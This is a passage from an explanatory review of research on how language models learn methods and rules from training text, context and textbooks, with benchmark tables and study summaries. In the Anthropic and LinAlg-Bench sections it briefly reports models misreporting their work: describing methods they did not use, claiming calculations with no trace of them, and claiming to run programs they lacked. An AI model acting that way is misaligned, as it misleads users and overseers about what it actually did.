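The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The full sample of five million documents did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers had little influence.

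The influential documents for mathematics instead tended to show a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. The same was true of the smaller model for 16 of the questions. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Another was a multiple-choice question whose correct option was the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Neither contained the numbers in the questions the models were asked.

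A document that influenced a model's answer to one question about slope also tended to influence its answers to the others. The same correlation appeared in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, but mostly not between factual questions, where the models drew on different documents for each question. Part of the correlation came from how the models laid out their steps. The wording of the questions can't explain it, because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

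The models also relied less on any single document for mathematics than for facts. Code was especially influential. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the mathematical rankings as in the training data overall.

#### How far the tracing can be trusted

The biggest weakness of the study by Ruis and colleagues is that it searched only five million documents, a small sample of the pretraining data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample, including some that state the answers they gave. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract small numbers. But they acknowledge that their evidence is not proof, and that models can still memorise test answers that appear often enough.

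The study is the most direct evidence that pretrained models learn methods as well as facts from text. It does not separate the effect of a textbook's rules from that of its worked examples, since the influential documents included both. Some were nearly pure exposition, though. The slope formula and the JavaScript function describe a calculation without performing it, much like the source code in Cook and colleagues' experiments. But those documents influenced a model that had already trained on billions of other pages, which is a very different situation from a model seeing a rule for the first time.

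### Arithmetic by many small rules

A model does not necessarily learn to use the methods described in its training text. Textbooks teach children to add in columns and carry, and explanations of this are common online. However, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J did arithmetic quite differently. The models had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without writing any steps.

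The researchers looked for the parts of the model that do the calculation by replacing one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how the answer's probability changed. Most of the calculation took place in the model's neurons. A neuron is a small unit that adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state when that state matches a certain pattern. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to produce the right answers.

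Each of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others responded to an even first number, to results with a particular remainder, or to two equal numbers. For 226 − 68, the first neuron slightly raises the probability of every number from 150 to 180. Neurons that follow other rules add small effects, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

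They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because several rules support each answer. On the problems the model got wrong, the rules gave the correct number less support. The researchers had expected too few rules to apply to these problems, but slightly more applied to them than to the problems the model got right.

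Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout pretraining, which let Nikankin and colleagues follow the small rules as they formed. The rules appeared gradually and already accounted for most of the performance of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of a different method at any stage, so Pythia did not later replace its small rules with the textbook method.

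This falls between memorising individual sums and learning the general procedure. Such a model can solve problems that were not in its training text, and would pass a test with a few new inputs, but it will fail on some numbers for no reason that a person adding in columns would recognise. The way Llama 3 splits text into tokens may have encouraged this. Every number up to 999 is a single token, so the model does not receive the separate digits that column addition depends on. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something else.

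Researchers have since found the same kinds of rule in other settings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum, the tens digit, or whether the sum is even. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations in symbols, as word problems and in Python code. A compact set of neurons carried out the calculations in all three formats, usually following the same kinds of rule.

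Models often solve a problem in one format and fail in another. Naganna and colleagues corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction by copying the activity of neurons shared across formats from a successful run into a failed one. Both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activity may simply have transferred the answer. But the shared neurons do suggest that these models learn arithmetic once rather than separately for equations, stories and code, which matters because a textbook moves between all three.

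### The method a model describes

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case in which a model described its own method incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had combined two parallel paths to get 95, without carrying. One path estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

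Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to add because adding helped it predict numbers. It had stored the textbook's rule but used a different method to add. A model's correct explanation is therefore weak evidence about how it reached its answer.

The full study, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, also shows that a model can get practice at addition from texts that contain no written sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, the part of Claude that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 helped predict the minute at which an observation would end. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same part helped predict the year. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this part with the one that adds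 two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This is evidence against the claim that training a model to predict text rewards only recall. A model can't memorise the year of every volume of every journal, and learning to add is a more efficient way to predict those years correctly. The model learned addition from texts in which it was useful for prediction, whether or not they explained it. If a textbook chapter states a rule but can be predicted without applying it, training on that chapter doesn't reward learning the rule in the same way.

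The tracing method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, and the study covers a few short prompts that the model answered without writing out its steps. A model that writes out its steps can use them to reach its answer, though Anthropic found that it doesn't always do so. Claude did calculate the square root of 64 when finding the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one.

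### From three rows to five

A textbook's rule usually covers problems of any size, so making the problem larger is a good way to test whether a model can follow the rule. Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, did this with matrices, which are square tables of numbers. One of their tasks was to find a matrix's determinant, a single number that textbooks define by the formula

det A = a₁₁M₁₁ − a₁₂M₁₂ + a₁₃M₁₃ − …

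The a's are the numbers in the first row. Each M is the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting the first row and the column containing that a. The same rule works for larger matrices, but a matrix with three rows requires 3 two-row determinants, one with four rows requires 12, and one with five rows requires 60. A single sign error makes the final answer wrong.

The researchers tested ten models between December 2025 and May 2026, giving each model 50 determinants of each size and one attempt per determinant. The models could write out their steps but couldn't run code.

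| Model | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral Large | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 86% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 22% | 0% |

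Every model could use the rule on small matrices, so the failures on larger ones don't come from a gap in the training text. Across all the benchmark's tasks, wrong signs were the most common error on matrices with three rows, but with five rows, nearly half the failures came from models giving up the calculation or making up its results. Many of these came from a harder task, finding a matrix's eigenvalues, which requires computing a determinant that contains an unknown and then solving the resulting equation. Models often set this up correctly, wrote that it was complicated, and then claimed to run a program that they didn't have. No model solved more than 3 of the 30 eigenvalue problems for matrices with five rows.

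Textbooks also teach Gaussian elimination, which finds determinants in fewer operations by subtracting multiples of one row from another. Agarwal and colleagues told five of the weaker models to use it on determinants with five rows. It hardly helped most of them. Mistral Large did best, solving 26.9% of the problems it had previously failed. Each step of the method depends on the fractions produced by the last, so an early error carries through the rest of the calculation.

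The researchers attribute the failures to a limit on working memory. That may be true of the weaker models, but two of the ten made no errors on determinants. One of them, o1, is older than most of the others and was built to reason at length before answering. Its result fits the idea that models learn to apply a familiar rule through more steps mainly by practicing long solutions, rather than by training on more text about matrices. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it, and limits on answer length may have lowered some models' scores.

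Newer models have since overtaken all ten in the table. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as the three best models overall. A useful test of these models would probably need matrices with more than five rows.

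## Reading the textbook at the time of use

Several of the earlier experiments, including those with film articles and invented functions, compared training a model on a text with putting the text in its context. Models usually did better with the text in context. But those texts were short, whereas a textbook can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and its later chapters make little sense without the earlier ones.

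### The same facts in the weights and in the context

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its context. (For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context, because the model performed worse on very long inputs.) They then tested the model on statements that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

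One set was the list of invented celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had used to show the reversal curse. With the whole list in its context, the model matched descriptions to names almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it tended to output names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description. Another set contained pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. On these, the model scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much higher with the statements in its context.

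The gap between reading and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After fine-tuning on these, the model could reverse some of the relations. They suggest that other statements in the articles helped by linking the terms indirectly. For example, a text containing "birds include eagles" may also mention that eagles have wings, which helps connect eagles to birds. A textbook is more like these articles than like a list of celebrities, so fine-tuning on one may generalise better than the reversal curse suggests. Reading still did better overall, but neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the articles.

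Lampinen and colleagues then used reading to improve training. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied when combined with all the others. They added these inferences to the training data and fine-tuned Gemini on it. On many of the tests, this matched or beat reading the documents at the time of use. The documents already implied these inferences, but writing them out lets next-token training store them directly.

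The advantage of reading also depends on the model and the words in the text. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests when it read the articles than when it trained on them. The larger version did much worse at reading about the celebrities when nonsense replaced their names. The study covered only one family of models.

### An invented kind of derivative

The same study includes a preliminary experiment on a mathematical procedure. Lampinen and colleagues invented the "derivatoid", which transforms an expression in roughly the way that differentiation does, but by different rules. Here du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v:

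| Expression | Derivatoid |
|---|---|
| c · xᵉ | (c + e) · xᵉ⁺² |
| bˣ | xᵇ |
| sin x | meep x |
| u · v | v · u + du · dv |

The derivatoid of 3x² is therefore 5x⁴, whereas its ordinary derivative is 6x. The derivatoid of 2ˣ is x², and the derivatoid of 3x² · 2ˣ is 2ˣ · 3x² + 5x⁴ · x².

The model received solved examples but no statement of the rules. Some combinations, such as an exponential multiplied by a logarithm, appeared only in the test. With few examples, reading them generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding examples steadily improved fine-tuning but hardly changed how well reading worked. A textbook may work through only two or three examples of each method, which favours reading.

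The scores warrant caution because they measured how much an answer's text overlapped with the correct text, not whether the answer was right. Half of the correct answer for a product is the original expression with its factors swapped, so a model could earn a good deal of credit without knowing the rules.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence to each training answer that named the types of function involved. With eight examples, this helped only when the sentence came before the answer. The benefit may therefore have come from the model writing out a useful step during the test rather than from learning the procedure better.

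### Looking things up while writing a proof

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* is the study that comes closest to a student working through exercises with the book open. Kong, Gu and colleagues took 5,183 proof problems from 158 university mathematics textbooks. They removed the exercises and their solutions from the books but kept the definitions, explanations, theorems and proofs of general results. The average book had 56 sections and 208,000 tokens.

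The model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, could consult the book that a problem came from by opening the table of contents, searching for a keyword, or reading a whole section. It could alternate between reading and reasoning for up to eight turns before giving its proof.

One exercise concerned matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of linearly independent vectors. It asked for a proof that two ways of shrinking a matroid, restriction and contraction, can be interchanged. At first the model misread the notation and concluded that the two sides of the equation couldn't be equal. It opened the table of contents and searched for the exercise's number, which led it to a different result with the same number. It then read the surrounding section, where it found that M.F means contracting M so that the set F remains. The section also gave formulas for the rank r, the size of the largest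 independent subset:

r(Z) in M|F = r(Z) in M

r(Z) in M.F = r(Z ∪ F̄) − r(F̄), with both ranks taken in M

Here M|F is M restricted to F, Z is any subset of F, and F̄ is everything outside F. The section had stated this result but left its proof to the exercise. Once the notation was clear, the model proved the result by showing that both sides have the same rank on every set.

The researchers trained the model on 4,557 problems with reinforcement learning. Another model, GLM-5.2, reviewed each proof eight times against the book's solution, and a proof counted as correct only if it passed every review. A correct proof earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. If the model had consulted the book at least once, a correct proof also earned a bonus, which fell from 1 to 0.25 during training. A frozen copy of the original model rated each lookup, and those it rated harmful, such as reading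 the same section twice for no reason, received less credit.

For comparison, they trained other copies without a book, or with a fixed selection of its text supplied in advance. The table shows accuracy on 626 test problems.

| Use of the book | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 68.5% |
| Sections chosen by keyword search | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| Sections in the book's order, up to 64,000 tokens | 56.7% | 72.2% |
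| The section that the exercise came from | 60.9% | 71.0% |
| Browsing | 51.5% | 79.5% |

Before training, the model did worse when it could browse the book than when it had no book. It could use the text, since sections chosen by a keyword search raised its score by 6.5 points, but it had more trouble choosing what to read. After training, browsing gave the best results of the five setups.

Browsing was also the best method on books and subjects left out of the training. On probability and statistics, which the training problems didn't cover, the model trained to browse scored 86.7%, against 74.1% for the copy trained without a book. Its lead was about the same on new problems from the training books (65.5% against 53.8%). The model seems to have learned a way of working that transfers to new books, not just the contents of the ones it practised on.

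### How much the book contributed

Some of the improvement had nothing to do with reading. When the researchers took away the book and the browsing tool, the model trained to browse still scored 71.7%, up from 55.7% before training. To find out what the book added, they also gave it altered books:

| What the model could consult | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise's own textbook | 51.5% | 79.5% |
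| The same book without nine random sections | 53.0% | 79.8% |
| The same book without the source section and its neighbours | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Another textbook on the same subject | 49.6% | 75.2% |
| No book and no browsing tool | 55.7% | 71.7% |

Removing the source section meant deleting the section the exercise came from, the four before it and the four after it. This lowered accuracy by 5.2 points more than deleting nine sections from elsewhere in the book, which made no real difference. The loss of accuracy therefore came from losing relevant material, not from damage to the book's structure.

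This is better evidence for the book's value than the 7.8-point difference between 79.5% and 71.7%. Removing the whole book also removed the browsing instructions and the chance to work in several turns, whereas the two deletions left everything else the same. But 5.2 points may understate what the book contributed, because a model that can't find a theorem in one section may find an equivalent in another.

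The untrained model shows a similar gap of 4.0 points between the two deletions, so training did little to increase what the model gained from the most relevant pages. Training mainly improved the model's proofs in general and kept browsing from interfering with them.

A further comparison points in the same direction. Kong and colleagues trained versions of the browsing model without the bonus, without the ratings of lookups, or without either:

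| Reward | Accuracy | Attempts that used the book |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.5% | 36.9% |
| Correct proofs only | 74.9% | 6.7% |
| Correct proofs and rated lookups | 76.2% | 7.0% |
| Correct proofs and the bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| All three | 79.5% | 58.4% |

When the model was rewarded only for correct proofs, it almost stopped opening the book, yet it reached 74.9%, 6.4 points above the copy trained without a book. Reading can explain very little of that difference. The rest may be due to the instructions in the prompt or chance variation between training runs.

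The books may have helped little because the model already knew most of what was in them. Before training, and without a book, it could prove more than half of the test problems, which covered well-known subjects. One problem was to prove that a random walk keeps returning to its starting point in one or two dimensions but not in three or more, which is a standard theorem in probability. A book on an unfamiliar theory would contain more that was new to the model, but the model might also find it much harder to follow.

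### New rules in the context

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 expert-written texts models were unlikely to have seen. The texts include the laws of a fictional country, an invented programming language and altered mathematical definitions. Without the texts, a model could solve fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the texts in context, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

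Mathematical systems were among the hardest for the models. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks that required them to apply a new formalism, for instance to construct a proof, while every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules. Performance also fell as the texts got longer, with Claude Opus 4.5 dropping by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

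These figures are low partly because the marking is strict. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any of them fails. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would complete only 24% of the tasks. Some requirements concern format, and 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke at least one of these, although many of those answers also ignored or misapplied something in the text.

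In one example, a manual described the software for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked for an urgent delivery using a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the documented step for requesting airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four requirements. The model failed to apply the manual fully, rather than to understand it.

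*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements and found that 95.5% followed from the task or the text, most from explicit statements, so the models usually had the information they needed. Yet twelve existing methods for helping a model work with its context gave little improvement over supplying the whole text.

Dou and colleagues did not test people, so there is no human score for comparison. Newer models have probably improved on these results. Training with textbooks seems to help slightly. Kong and colleagues' model rose from 14.8% to 17.1% on *CL-bench* after learning to browse, while the copy trained on the same proofs without a book reached 16.2%. But the browsing model scored slightly lower than before on tasks that involve carrying out a procedure.

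### A textbook on a subject the model has never met

An invented rule system still draws on subjects that a model knows. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a more demanding test. Developers would train a language model on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, for these reasons:

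1. The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them.
2. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads, so it has to build any new understanding in its hidden states.
3. It computes each token by passing its input once through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers before it have worked out.
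4. Understanding the later concepts from scratch takes more steps in sequence than there are layers.
5. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help, because the model has to understand its own notes from scratch whenever it produces another token.

According to Byrnes, studying the same book for weeks changes a student's brain, so a sentence about row operations that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the third. The model's reasoning, however, does not make the sentence any more familiar to it.

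Critics have mostly attacked the fifth premise. When a model writes a token, a result from its last layer becomes an input to its first. After working out what a matrix does, the model could write a short explanation for later passes to start from. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit its early layers, to notice when it hasn't understood something, and to try another explanation.

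A related reply is that stored activations might serve the same purpose as changed weights. A language model keeps some of its internal results for every token it has read and uses them when it processes new ones. After a good explanation of matrices, the stored results for the explanation's final words could represent the new concept for later use. However, each layer can use only stored results from the same depth, so the early layers can't use what the late layers computed about an earlier word unless the model has written it out as text.

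Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations. Byrnes argues that any notes the model writes for itself only make the textbook longer, and that no text, however long, could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model with no previous exposure to linear algebra. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation by mechanically following written rules, as a computer does, but considers this an unrealistic way to make progress in a subject.

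The disagreement is about how much the model has to understand at once. Suppose the book defines an eigenvector of a matrix A as a nonzero vector v for which Av is a multiple of v, and an exercise asks whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The model can copy out the definition, find the rule for multiplying, and calculate 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is 3 times (1, 1), so the answer is yes. Each step uses one definition and some arithmetic, so the model never has to work out the whole subject in a single pass through its layers. Models can already follow invented rules from a prompt in this way.

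So the fourth premise seems too strong when the model is carrying out a procedure. It is more plausible for a hard proof, where the model has to recognize which of several hundred unfamiliar results might be relevant before writing anything about them. Byrnes's prediction is about questions of that kind, so success with routine exercises wouldn't refute it.

In support, Byrnes pointed out that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data and that mathematicians had not yet seen language models produce useful new concepts. These remarks predate the proofs of late 2026 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the proofs don't test the prediction, because the models that found them had trained on an enormous amount of mathematics.

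### Models trained only on old text

Nobody appears to have tried this experiment with linear algebra. The closest experiments use models trained only on text from before a certain date, which contains nothing about later subjects. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They wanted to know whether models trained on text older than the digital computer could learn to program from examples in their context.

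Models of several sizes were given a few Python functions as examples and asked to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The only correct programs were a single line long or made a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the context included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models improved slowly, but models of the same design trained on web pages, which include a great deal of code, did far better.

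This result fits Byrnes's prediction but gives it little support. The models received examples of programs but no explanation of the symbols, so nothing in their context resembled a textbook. They were also weak for their size. Much of their training text came from scanned pages full of errors, and in a controlled comparison, a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Automatic cleanup of the text raised this to about 70%.

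Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some New Deal laws. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can let such facts in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for this using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, later text has leaked into its training data. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may have come from a modern account.

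Removing a subject would be harder than removing a period, since a paper on statistics or physics may use matrices throughout without mentioning linear algebra. A cutoff date would have to be very early to exclude linear algebra, because mathematicians were already working with matrices in the nineteenth century. It would be easier to pick a subject that began after the cutoff. Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers appeared in 1936, for example, so a researcher could give a model like talkie a textbook on the theory of computation and ask it to do the exercises.

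Another project with old text, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, changes the model's weights instead. Its developer trained the model on 22 billion tokens from before 1900 and then on physics texts, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on a physics test, but since every stage changed its weights, the score doesn't measure how well a model learns from a book in context.

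### Turning a document into a change of weights

Even if Byrnes is right that new understanding has to be in the weights, a model might learn from a book quickly, provided that reading the book could change its weights. One reply to the thought experiment cited a method that does this, though Byrnes doesn't regard it as real continual learning. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to turn a document into LoRA weights for a language model, much as *Parametric Skills* does with descriptions of skills. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context.

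The method builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, the training reduces the difference

KL( P(y | x, c) ‖ P′(y | x) )

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. P comes from the original model with the document in its context, and P′ comes from the changed model without it. Ordinary distillation repeats this training for every new document. Charakorn and colleagues trained their network once, on a large collection of documents and questions, and it can then handle a new document in less than a second.

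On SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases from a short passage, a model with two billion weights then reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Ordinary distillation scored lower and took more than 100 seconds per passage, although the researchers expect it to overtake their method with enough training questions. The savings grow with the length of the text. Keeping 128,000 tokens in context took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while the LoRA weights took less than 50 megabytes.

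The network also worked on texts longer than those it had trained on. In one test, it had to store a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. It did so almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times as many as the language model could read at once.

These tests measure storage and extraction. The closest to mathematics was DROP, whose questions require counting, comparing or calculating with numbers in a passage. On DROP, the model kept only about 66% of the performance it had with the passage in context, the lowest figure of the three reading tests. None of the tests required the model to carry out a procedure described in a document.

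*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. After one reading of an unfamiliar document of up to 4,096 tokens, the changed model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens when given the true preceding tokens, about 22 percentage points more than the original model. The developers have so far trained the system only to reproduce text and plan to fine-tune it on real tasks next.
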